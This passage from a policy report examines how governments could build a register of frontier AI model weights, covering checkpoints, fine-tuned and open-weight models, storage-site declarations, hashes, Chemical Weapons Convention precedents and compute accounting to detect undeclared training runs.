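It is even less certain that the law covers models a company never meant to sell. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the AI Act excludes whatever they keep in-house. Her example is the research prototype in the Hugging Face breach, and she thinks the question is especially pressing when AI systems help to build their successors, which is mostly internal work. Her reading may prevail, but until a court agrees, a company can argue that a tool for its own researchers was never on the market. A register of every finished model above the threshold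 would include such tools however that argument was settled.

Both forecasts also leave out these models, because Kumar and Manning count releases and Epoch AI's projections cover only publicly known models. Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of how many unreleased models there are, so a government should treat the forecasts as a minimum for its workload.

When a company retires a model, it stops offering the model to customers, but the weights stay where they were stored. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Retired models would drop off the list if the duty to declare applied only to models on sale. Basing the duty on possession would keep them on the list with very little extra work.

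A company might also delete an old model shortly before the duty to declare began. The CWC made states declare even production plants they had demolished, and the same approach would require one line giving the model's name, compute and deletion date. If a copy surfaced later, officials would at least know that the company had claimed to have deleted it.

### Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions

A training run produces many checkpoints, and a compute threshold applied to each file would cover most of them. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it passed the EU threshold about 26 per cent of the way through. If Meta had saved 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, about 147 of them would have been above it. Most would be nearly identical to their neighbours, and many would have no use after the run.

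Epoch AI counts one model per training run. A register could do the same and also record how many checkpoints the developer has kept. A checkpoint should get its own line if staff use it or if it has gone to another company. When OpenAI quarantined its prototype, the first sweep missed the last model that staff shut down, which is a reason not to leave checkpoints out altogether.

The developer's own fine-tuned versions can go under the same entry. When another company does the fine-tuning, the EU's test for a new model is whether the work used more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Steptoe describes exceeding that threshold as an indication that the changes have significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

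For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than Inflection used to train Inflection-2 in 2023, so very few firms will reach it by accident. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high cutoff as a balance between innovation and regulation. The cutoff also spares the many small firms that adapt a model to their own documents.

The test is much weaker as a guide to danger, because stripping a model's safeguards or training it on specialised hacking examples takes a tiny fraction of a third of the original training compute. On a literal reading, the test also ignores accumulation. If three firms in turn each add 30 per cent of the original compute to a model, the final version has had 1.9 times the original training compute, but no firm has crossed the one-third threshold.

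A better test for an inventory is whether the owner would give officials a different answer about a fine-tuned version than about its parent model. A version that scores clearly higher on a dangerous-capability test would get its own entry, as would one held by a different company, but a customer-service version wouldn't. Companies could abuse the judgement this requires, and a fixed percentage is easier to enforce. But listing every fine-tuned version would make the few that matter hard to find.

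### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can declare the model's name, compute, completion date and hash, but it can't list the copies, so it would write "public" in the field for holders. The entry is still useful because anyone can compute the hash from the published file. An inspector who finds a closed company running those weights can therefore see where they came from.

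Only a model's developer should have to declare it. The CWC makes a state declare whatever chemical weapons it possesses, whoever made them. Applied literally to weights, that rule would require every university and hobbyist with a copy of Llama 3.1 405B to file a declaration, and the register would fill with information that nobody could use. Holding an unchanged public model shouldn't require a declaration, but if a company trains one further and keeps the result private, the test for fine-tuned versions should apply.

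It is also difficult to get declarations from developers outside a government's reach. If a developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU and another firm builds the model into a product there, the EU guidelines treat that firm as the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission can then contact that firm, but a firm that only downloaded the model may know little about how much compute was used to train it.

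Open weights also limit how long a full declaration of a closed model is worth requiring. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Once anyone can download a model as capable as one in a company's storage, knowing where the company keeps its copies does less to protect the public. A government could then reasonably stop requiring the company to list its storage sites. However, Epoch's comparison covers only hacking. The closed model's name and hash would also still help show that it was older than any later cap on training.

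### An invented developer

Ferrymoor is an imaginary American developer with customers in Europe. On 1 January 2027 it has ten sets of weights in storage. The table shows how three rules apply to them.

The EU rule covers models above 10^25 FLOP that are on the EU market or meant for it. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. The high bar covers models above 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest known training run, following the idea that the threshold should start above today's models. The fixed-date rule, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, covers every model above 10^25 FLOP that Ferrymoor finished training after 1 January 2022 and still has. Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions are listed under the parent model.

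| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Finished | Status | EU rule | High bar | Fixed-date rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 8 × 10^24 | March 2023 | Retired, files kept | No | No | No |
| F2 | 2 × 10^25 | February 2024 | Withdrawn from sale in November 2025, files kept | Arguably not | No | Yes |
| F3 | 4 × 10^25 | October 2024 | Open-weight since that month | Yes, by August 2027 | No | Yes, without locations |
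| F3-Med | F3 plus 5 × 10^23 | January 2025 | Ferrymoor's fine-tuned version for hospitals, on sale | Part of F3 | No | Under F3 |
| F4 | 1.2 × 10^26 | June 2025 | On sale since July 2025 | Yes, by August 2027 | No | Yes |
| F4-mini | 5 × 10^24 | September 2025 | Distilled from F4, on sale | No | No | No |
| F5 midpoint | 1.5 × 10^26 | January 2026 | Checkpoint kept for research | Part of F5 | No | Under F5 |
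| F5 | 3 × 10^26 | March 2026 | On sale | Yes, before training ended | No | Yes |
| F5-R | 4 × 10^26 | July 2026 | Separate run for internal research only | Probably not | No | Yes |
| F6 | 6 × 10^26 | September 2026 | Built for sale, shelved after safety tests | Yes, before training ended | No | Yes |

On the day of the snapshot, EU law would have required notices for only F5 and F6. Notices for F3 and F4 would follow by August. The Commission would have no notice for F5-R, which was trained more heavily than any model Ferrymoor sells, and might never receive one for F2. It would have a notice for the shelved F6 only because Ferrymoor had meant to sell it. If the company had described F6 as a research model from the start, the Commission would probably have no notice for it either.

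Under the high bar, Ferrymoor's list would start out empty. Its first entry would be a future model, such as an F7 that finishes training in the spring with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The rule's designers intend this, and it would save Ferrymoor some work. But if governments later agreed to cap new training, they would have no record that F5-R and F6 existed before the cap.

The fixed-date rule produces six entries covering eight of the ten files. It is the only one of the three rules certain to include F5-R. A company with good records could probably compile the list in a few days, though Ferrymoor would have to trust the government with the fact that F5-R and F6 exist.

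F1 and F4-mini fall outside all three rules. Leaving out F1 does little harm, since it is weak and old. Leaving out F4-mini is worse, because it outscored F2 in Ferrymoor's own tests, and F2 took four times the compute and is on the list. The CWC handles a similar problem by making states declare a mixture of chemicals under its most toxic component. A register could likewise require an entry for any model trained mainly on the outputs of a listed one. That would bring in many cheap and harmless models, so a government might limit the requirement to models that match a listed one on an agreed set of tests. Ferrymoor's list would then have seven entries and omit only F1.

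## Whether storage sites and copies can be listed accurately and safely

Once a government has decided which models to list, it must still decide whether to ask where their weights are stored. The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to declare the coordinates of every bunker. That made sense for hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent, which need a bunker, but weights take up far less space.

### The size of the file

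The size of a weights file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Mistral Large 4, the newest large model from the French company Mistral, has about a trillion weights, so it takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, a common format for training. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral also planned versions at one byte and half a byte per weight. These would take up about 1 terabyte and 0.5 terabytes.

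Only about 50 billion of the weights are used for a given token, because the model sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts. This reduces the computation needed to run the model but not the size of the file, since the next token may go through different parts.

A 4-terabyte portable drive fits in a shirt pocket and can hold two copies of the largest version or eight of the smallest. The biggest data center drives hold more than 100 terabytes, enough for at least 50 copies of the largest version.

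Checkpoints can be bigger than the weights alone because the training program also saves running averages for every weight, so that it can restart an interrupted run. This can bring the total to around 12 terabytes for a model of this size. Someone who only wants to run the model can discard the averages.

The format also affects which machines can run the model. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* gives the requirements for an earlier Mistral model with 675 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is 1.35 terabytes, more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory in a server with eight H200 chips, so the model has to run across several servers. At one byte per weight it fits on one H200 server, and at half a byte it fits on one server with older H100 chips. A developer with a mixture of chips therefore has good reason to keep the same model in several formats, each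 a different file.

### Where the copies are

Suppose that F5, the model that the imaginary developer Ferrymoor has on sale, also has a trillion weights and runs on servers of eight chips. Its weights might be in these places on an ordinary day:

| Place | Copies of F5 | Sites | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | 41 (the final version and 40 checkpoints) | 1 | Ferrymoor |
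| Backups | 2 | 2 | A storage company |
| Ferrymoor's servers for customers | 4,000 | 5 | Ferrymoor |
| Partner clouds | 1,500 | 3 | The cloud companies |
| Outside evaluator | 1 | 1 | The evaluator |
| Government network | 1 | 1 | The government |

That makes 5,545 copies at 13 sites. Each evening, as demand falls, Ferrymoor switches 1,000 servers to other work, and each morning it loads F5 onto 1,000 servers, though not always the same ones. The list of copies therefore changes 2,000 times a day. If Ferrymoor took the 30 days that the CWC allowed for a first declaration, the list of copies would change about 60,000 times in that period, while the list of sites might not change at all.

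An official would need a live feed from Ferrymoor's scheduling software to know the number of copies. That would be far more intrusive than a declaration, and it still wouldn't cover the machines that other companies run.

Partner clouds make it harder to list even the storage sites. When Mistral released Large 3, The Decoder reported that customers could get it through Mistral's own service, the hosting site Hugging Face, and the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Together AI. Mistral had published the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model has to arrange for a copy on each partner's machines, and may know only the cloud region that holds it, which can include many buildings. The cloud company knows the address, so a law could require it to report the weights it hosts, as the Chemical Weapons Convention required states to declare foreign chemical weapons on their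 territory.

Outside evaluators hold a copy of the weights only under some access arrangements. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a developer give them access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. Supplied hardware can put a copy in the evaluator's office, while an API does not. The Code also expects evaluators to get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so a copy at a small evaluator's office could be the one most attractive to thieves.

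Copies on government networks are the hardest to list. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), in May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed guards took the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. They had to carry the weights in because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network with no outside connection. OpenAI presumably can't check remotely whether that copy still exists or someone has made another.

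Secrecy law may also stop a company from telling a foreign regulator about such a copy. The Code lets signatories redact their reports to the Commission where national security law requires it. An international declaration with the same exception would leave out the copies that rival governments care about most.

There may soon be more copies of this kind. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (August 2026) described a plan for companies to voluntarily submit their latest frontier models for government testing before release. Each submission would add at least one copy if the testers need the weights on a classified network, but none if they work through an API.

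### The registry in the EU's Code of Practice

Appendix 4.2 of the Code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, comes closest among current rules to requiring a list of storage places. It asks signatories to account for every stored copy of their unreleased weights through "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations". That registry is more detailed than the CWC's list of stores because it covers individual machines.

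Under the appendix, a signatory also controls access on every device that stores the weights and gets an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into memory that loses its data when the power goes off. It limits who can enter the data center and regularly inspects the site for unauthorised people and devices. A signatory may replace any of these measures, or the registry itself, with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office.

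The Code doesn't define "unreleased". It could mean models that are not yet on sale, which would leave out most of Ferrymoor's copies of F5. It is probably better read as weights that the public can't download, because the security duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. On that reading, a model that millions of people use through an API still counts as unreleased. The Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of its purpose also favours this broader meaning.

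The registry duty can end when a developer publishes a model's weights, as may have happened with Mistral Large 4. Mistral opened API access to the model on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The Code's chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and Mistral's documents don't state whether Large 4 is one. If it is, the duty applied to it during those 23 days and then ended. Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice-president, told Journal du Net that copies all over the internet make it much harder to cut off access to a model.

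The Code also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. Most retired models from 2023 and 2024 would qualify, so a company could leave them off its registry even while it keeps the files. The comparison is less clear for recent models. Journal du Net reported early results in which Mistral Large 4 trailed GPT-6 Astra on a software engineering test but scored three times as high on a test of legal work, so neither model is simply inferior to the other. A company seeking the exemption could choose tests that favoured its argument.

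The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the big Chinese developers aren't on the list. Many of the signatories are small firms with no systemic-risk model, so the safety and security chapter doesn't apply to them. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

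The company keeps the registry internally. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report describing all its security measures, so the office should learn that a registry exists but not what it contains. The Code lists four kinds of document that the office may request, covering architecture, integration into products, evaluations and safety measures. The registry isn't among them, though a company must also be able to show the office, on request, that it has followed the chapter. The Commission's power to demand information would probably cover the registry too.

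The public learns even less, because companies may remove anything from their published summaries that would weaken their security. Outsiders therefore have hardly any evidence of whether a company's registry is accurate or months out of date. The Code calls for independent security reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate, and the AI Office receives the reports, subject to confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

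### Keeping fewer copies

Interest in tracking copies predates the Code. A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, advised developers to move all copies onto a small number of monitored systems with controlled access, and to reduce the number of people with access. The Code names the report as guidance that companies can compare themselves with.

Storing weights at fewer sites can reduce the risk of theft. Suppose, as a simplification, that a thief has a 1 per cent chance each year of getting the weights from any one site, independently of the others. The chance of at least one successful theft in a year is then about 18 per cent with 20 sites and about 3 per cent with three. The real benefit may be larger, because a company with three sites can spend more on guarding each one.

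Developers have since reported some progress in protecting stored weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the files are large, this gives security staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, a 1-terabyte model would take more than eleven days to copy out. The limit doesn't help if someone steals a drive, or if another copy is on a system without the limit.

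OpenAI's July 2026 quarantine is the best public evidence of how one signatory kept track of research weights. Researchers had been keeping copies in their own storage locations, so at least some weights were still not confined to a few locked-down systems two years after RAND advised this. OpenAI hasn't explained whether the registry omitted the checkpoint that the first sweep missed or the staff doing the sweep didn't use the registry.

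### What a thief would learn from the list

McKernon and colleagues raised the concern that a list of locations would help thieves. This applies least to the largest AI data centers, whose addresses are mostly public already because companies announce them, local officials approve the plans and satellites photograph the buildings. But outsiders don't know which of these data centers hold a particular model, or which smaller sites also have a copy. Any one copy contains the whole model, so a thief would do better to target a storage company or a small evaluator than a guarded data center. A leaked list of Ferrymoor's 13 sites would reveal these easier targets.

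Most ways of stealing weights don't begin with a site's street address. Many of the 38 that RAND described depend on stolen passwords, software flaws, bribed staff or tampered equipment. Someone attacking over the network would find the names of the machines and the people who manage them more useful than the address. A leak of the device-level registry that the Code describes would therefore do more damage than a leak of a site list, which is a good reason to keep that registry inside the company.

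A government in a serious conflict might want to destroy a rival's best model, and to do so it would need only the addresses where the weights are stored. Attacking one data center would achieve little if there were backups elsewhere. A complete list of sites would remove that protection, so the backup addresses are probably the list's most sensitive entries.

A register also creates a new target. The Code calls for a signatory to defend its weights against at least insiders and a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A regulator that held the site lists of every leading developer would attract foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more. The regulator would need better security than the Code's minimum, even though it might consult the lists only a few times a year.

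### Listing authorised sites

A developer could reduce both the paperwork and the risk by declaring the sites where it may keep a model, but not the individual copies at each site. For each site, it would give the address, the operator, the purpose and the models that may be there. It would add a new site to the list before any weights arrived. It wouldn't have to give advance notice of courier trips, because that notice would be more useful to a thief than to an official.

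If weights may be kept only at authorised sites, any copy elsewhere is a violation, even if no one has counted the legal copies. The drafters of an AI treaty saw the same advantage in declaring clusters of chips. Listing sites also makes mistakes easier to judge. A wrong entry in a list of 5,545 copies probably means a server restarted, while a missing site means someone sent the weights to a place the company didn't report.

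The main limitation is that a site can be very large. If Ferrymoor lists a campus with ten buildings, an employee can move a checkpoint from a locked vault to an office computer without leaving the authorised site. The company's internal registry should record the move, but the regulator's list won't show it. A government could ask for the building or room, but the list would then need more updates and be more useful to thieves.

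The list is safest if none of the sites on it is an easy target. A law could require each site to meet a security standard before it receives weights, which would push developers toward what RAND recommended and toward proposals to confine weights to a few registered data centers. But university evaluators might no longer be able to keep a copy of a model, and customers in countries without an approved data center might get slower service or none. The evaluators could still use an API, but they would see less of how the model works.

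### Filing hashes

Ferrymoor could also file a hash for F5 without listing an address. An official could check a 2-terabyte file against the hash in about 17 minutes at two gigabytes a second. If the hash leaked, it would reveal very little about the model.

One hash isn't enough, however, because each format of a model has its own. Mistral published its Large 3 generation in several compressed formats, each with a different hash from the original. Even splitting a file into different pieces changes the hash of every piece. Ferrymoor could submit the hash of its full-precision master and declare how it makes the other versions. An inspector could then watch the company convert the master and check that the result matches the file on a customer-facing server. This works only if the conversion produces an identical file every time, so the company would have to keep the original software and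 settings.

Hash matching is also easy to evade. Changing one of a trillion weights by the smallest possible amount changes the hash but leaves the model's behaviour practically unchanged. A match is strong evidence that two files are identical, but a mismatch is almost no evidence that the models are meaningfully different. A company can therefore use a hash to show that its model is the one it declared, but hashes can't be used to find copies it has disguised.

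A leaked hash could also help someone selling stolen weights prove to buyers that the weights are genuine. Ferrymoor could prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before computing the hash and revealing the number only during an inspection. But the official could not then recognise a stray copy without Ferrymoor's help. As a reasonable compromise, the regulator could hold the ordinary hashes under strict security and give other governments only hashes made with the secret number.

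Matching a stored file also doesn't prove that the company is running that file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using secure areas built into AI chips that run only software both sides have approved. The chip could show that the weights being evaluated are the ones in use, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. According to the paper, basic versions will probably be available soon, but existing chips probably couldn't withstand a well-resourced state.

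### Reading the registry on the premises

An inspector could instead read the registry at the developer's office and leave it there. The regulator would hold only a short declaration listing the models, their hashes and perhaps the number of sites. The inspector would choose registry entries at random and ask to see the devices. The developer would then hash the files on its own machine while the inspector watched and compared the results with the declared hashes, so the inspector would never handle the weights.

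Checking a random sample of registry entries is a fairly efficient way to find careless record-keeping. If 5 per cent of the entries are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is much worse at finding a single false entry. If there is one among 2,000, a sample of 60 has only a 3 per cent chance of including it. No sample drawn from the registry can include a copy that the company left out, so searching for undeclared copies needs other methods.

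The information would also be less convenient in an emergency. If a model had to be shut down at night, an official without the list would depend on the company to respond, and the company might be the one that had lost control. A third party, such as a court or a notary, could hold a sealed copy of the site list and open it only on a formal order, though its office would need guarding too.

Inspections also need skilled staff, who can earn more at the companies they inspect. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission in 2025 to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and pay technical experts much more than usual. Even with only a few skilled inspectors, an office could properly check a handful of companies, which may be enough while only about 5 to 15 are at the frontier.

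### How the OPCW keeps secrets

The OPCW has handled this kind of information since 1997, under the CWC's Confidentiality Annex. It may ask only for the minimum it needs. A state can designate the information it provides as confidential, and only staff who need it for their work may see it. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the five years after it. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

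The annex also lets plans, photographs and other papers that inspectors need for only one facility stay locked up there. This is a good precedent for leaving the detailed registry with the developer.

But the CWC is a poor model for weights in one respect. Under the same annex, the OPCW routinely passes each state's declarations to the other members so that they can judge whether it is complying. Sharing the locations of bunkers was tolerable because a thief who knew the address would still have had to get heavy munitions past the guards. If Ferrymoor's list went to all 193 members, its secrecy would depend on the least careful government among them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps most of what each state declares from the others. A register of weights would do better to follow that practice and tell other governments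 only that an inspection found no discrepancy.

Spies have also targeted the OPCW. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with equipment in their car for breaking into the organisation's Wi-Fi, and the Netherlands expelled them. If an employee leaks information, the OPCW's director-general can investigate, discipline the employee and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution, but the organisation isn't liable. Under similar rules, a developer whose list leaked would be unlikely to get compensation.

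If its site list leaked, Ferrymoor could copy F5 to a new backup site in an afternoon, securely delete the old copy and file a corrected address. A state couldn't have moved a bunker full of nerve agent in a week, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's freeze would have forbidden it anyway. Because weights can be moved so quickly, a leaked site list is much less harmful than leaked weights, provided that the company finds out about the leak before a thief arrives.

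## How missing models and copies could be found

An inspector can check whether each entry in a declaration is correct by visiting the places it names. Checking whether the list is complete is harder, because it doesn't show where else to look. Every entry could be accurate even if the company left out the model it most wanted to keep secret.

Baker and colleagues organise their scheme around this difference. Inspectors would check that what a company declares about its computing is true and within the rules. They would also look for undeclared work on known chips, and for undeclared chips. A company that means to cheat will target the weakest check, so the scheme is only about as good as that check. The company could also split a violation into pieces, each too small for its check to detect, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check's threshold lower than the rule's.

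Verification under the CWC mostly checks whether declarations are correct. According to the OPCW's verification annex, the first inspections are meant to confirm the accuracy of the declarations, and counting and sealing the declared stock does that well. If a member suspects an omission, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member did so between 1997 and 2025, and the undeclared weapons that were found came to light in other ways.

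### How undeclared chemical weapons came to light

Albania was a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention from its first day and had declared no chemical weapons. Late in 2002, its officials came across several hundred containers in bunkers in the hills outside Tirana. The containers held about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, nearly all of it mustard. The communist government, which fell about a decade before the discovery, had acquired the agent in the 1970s, probably from China. Albania declared the stock in 2003 and finished destroying it in July 2007, becoming the first country to destroy everything it had declared.

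The omission looks more like forgetfulness than deceit. The people who had known about the bunkers were gone, and there was hardly any paperwork. A company could lose track of a model in the same way if the engineer who made a backup left and nobody else knew what was on the disk.

Libya's omission was probably deliberate. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the treaty in early 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent in bulk containers, some 1,400 tonnes of precursor chemicals and more than 3,500 unfilled aerial bombs. Inspectors verified these stocks and visited repeatedly over the next seven years. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities told the OPCW that there was more. In January 2012 inspectors confirmed a further stock, which was much smaller than the declared one but included the mustard agent that Libya had already loaded into weapons, among them several hundred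 artillery shells.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors, and the last of this left the country in June 2014. By then the OPCW had set up a team to examine the declaration. The team took samples, read documents and interviewed people who had worked on the weapons. By 2015, samples from a military research site had shown traces of sarin and of VX, another nerve agent, that the declaration didn't explain. At a plant that Syria said had never made weapons, the team found evidence that workers had produced nerve agent or loaded it into munitions.

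Syria amended its declaration at least 17 times. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and settled only seven of them. Sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, almost three years after the declared stock had left Syria. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations examined impurities in the sarin and concluded that its makers had most likely used a precursor from Syria's original stockpile.

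Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new one gave inspectors access to documents, people and places they had never been able to see. The OPCW knew of more than 100 further locations that might have been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. In October 2025 its executive council approved a faster procedure for destroying on site whatever the inspectors found. By the start of 2026 the inspectors had visited only a minority of the locations, and nobody could say how much was left.

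Albanian officials came across their country's undeclared chemical weapons stock long after the government that had acquired it fell. In Libya, a new government reported the undeclared stock. In Syria, samples and interviews exposed many undeclared stocks while the old government was still in power, but eleven years of this work didn't produce a complete list. Counting declared weapons didn't expose the undeclared ones in any of the three countries.

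Sampling for nerve agents worked because they break down into recognisable chemicals that can stay in soil and concrete for years. Deleted weights leave no such residue in a building, but training a model leaves traces in chip use, bills and the memories of staff. A takeover, a bankruptcy or a new chief executive is the closest a company comes to a change of government. New managers have less reason to hide what their predecessors left out of a declaration, so a law could reasonably require a new one whenever control of a company changes.

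### Adding up a year of computing

Compute accounting is a way to search for undeclared training runs. The operator of a data center records what its chips did over a period, and inspectors check enough of the records to trust them. If the declared work used nearly all the computing the chips could have done, they could not also have done another large run.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose they reach 35 per cent of their theoretical speed. Together they perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, or roughly 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP over the approximately 31.5 million seconds in a year.

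For a company that can perform 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year, training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes less than 1 per cent of annual capacity, or about three days at full capacity. A model at California's threshold of 10^26 takes about 9 per cent, or 33 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the year's computing, the remaining 5 per cent is 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little to train an undeclared 10^26 model but enough for five at 10^25. To rule out even one 10^25 model, they would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

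The 35 per cent is the least reliable number in this calculation. If the company's engineers actually reach 40 per cent but don't admit it, the chips can do another 1.6 × 10^26 operations that are missing from the accounts, enough to train a model that takes 10^26 operations. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best speed a given job could reach is an open research problem. They suggest attaching power meters and other sensors to the chips and looking for jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that use more power than the declared work needs, and readings that don't fit the declared work.

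A dishonest operator could also hide training by claiming repeated work that never took place. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, so some repetition is innocent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes such a case, in which a run is declared at 10^25 FLOP but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the company in the example attributed 3 × 10^26 operations to training and falsely said that a third of them were repeats, it would have freed enough computing for a hidden 10^26 model.

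Inspectors can simplify the accounting by showing that some chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Training on thousands of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions mostly requires a small group of chips to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check this by examining the network equipment and watching it with cameras, without reading any code. The slow connections would hinder serving images and video, and better methods for training over slow connections could make the restriction useless.

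The table gives the share of a year's computing that one undeclared model would take, using the same speed per chip and the same 35 per cent. The middle row assumes that 60,000 of the company's chips are in restricted groups. The last row uses 1.7 million chips, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Chips that could train a large model | Year's capacity (FLOP) | Model of 10^25 | Model of 10^26 | Model of 5 × 10^26 |
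|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 0.9% | 9% | 45% |
| 40,000 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 2.3% | 23% | More than a year's capacity |
| 1.7 million | 1.9 × 10^28 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

Compute accounting therefore works worst on the companies with the most computing power, which are also the most likely to have a powerful unreleased model. If a company has 1.7 million chips, inspectors whose accounts are off by 3 per cent could miss a training run as large as Grok 4's. Baker and colleagues think methods based on outside sensors suit situations where it is acceptable for a small fraction of computing to go undeclared, but in a very large fleet even a small fraction is a lot of computing.

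### Copies, derivatives and old runs

This method can't find copies, because copying a 2-terabyte file from one disk to another takes almost none of the computation that the accounts add up. A company could make a thousand copies in a year and its accounts could still balance.

Accounting for a company's chip use would expose a hidden copy only if the copy had a great many users. Running a copy uses chips, but an eight-chip server is less than 0.01 per cent of a 100,000-chip fleet. A copy run on somebody else's servers doesn't appear in the company's accounts at all.

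Derivatives usually take too little computing to stand out. Ferrymoor, the imaginary developer, used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distil F4-mini from a larger model, which is under half a per cent of a year's computing at the 100,000-chip company. The fine-tuned version for hospitals took a tenth as much computing as F4-mini. Inspectors would need much more accurate accounts of computing use to notice either model.

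Old training runs are harder to check than new ones because the sensors weren't in place at the time. If a government installs power meters in 2027, they won't measure the power used in 2024. The chips may also have changed hands. A developer could have rented them from a cloud company that has since scrapped them, and the software logs of each job may have been lost with the servers.

Old training runs are in one respect easier for an inspector to check, because the fleets were smaller. In 2022 the main AI chip was Nvidia's A100, which performs about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. A company with 20,000 of them, running at 35 per cent of that speed, could do about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. GPT-4 would have used roughly 30 per cent of that. An inspector would have difficulty overlooking a run that size if any trustworthy record of the fleet's activity survives, and the purchase records for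 the chips at least set an upper limit on how many such runs there could have been. The hardest case is probably a model from 2025 or early 2026, when fleets were already huge and nobody was measuring them for this purpose.

### Logs and spending records

A training transcript is a detailed log of one training run, including the checkpoints, training data, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices), so that somebody else can repeat the run. Scher and Thiergart would have data center operators keep a registry of these transcripts. An inspector could pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat the training from the checkpoint at the start of each one with the same data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

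If Meta had saved 200 evenly spaced checkpoints while training Llama 3.1 405B, repeating five of the stretches of training between them would take 2.5 per cent of the original computing. If half the stretches were invented, five random checks would catch at least one about 97 per cent of the time, but they would usually miss a single invented stretch.

Repeating a declared run helps to find an undeclared one. A company that secretly trained a model for a month has to explain what its chips were doing, and the easiest way is to declare a run that never happened. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to construct a transcript that passes a simple repetition test without having done the work, so they want further tests designed to detect such fakes.

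The main practical obstacle is finding a data center that both sides trust to repeat the computation, since the transcript holds everything a rival would need to reproduce the model. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order. It is easier within one country, because a company could set aside a few of its own machines and let inspectors supervise them, as it might for checking hashes.

Transcripts can also mention a model that isn't on the list. For instance, an honest record of a distilled model has to identify the model whose answers it learned from. If Ferrymoor declared F4-mini but omitted F4, an inspector could ask what had produced the several billion words of training data. If Ferrymoor declared F4 but omitted F4-mini, an inspector could find the large job that produced this data in F4's server logs, see that it had no customer, and ask what it was for. This is probably the most useful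 test for derivatives.

Access logs offer the best chance of finding copies through records. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice should have logs of who read the weights and where they went. A transfer to a machine that isn't in the registry is worth investigating, even if the copy no longer exists. But the company itself writes these logs, and they start only when it sets up the system. Checkpoints that researchers copied freely in 2023 may have left no record.

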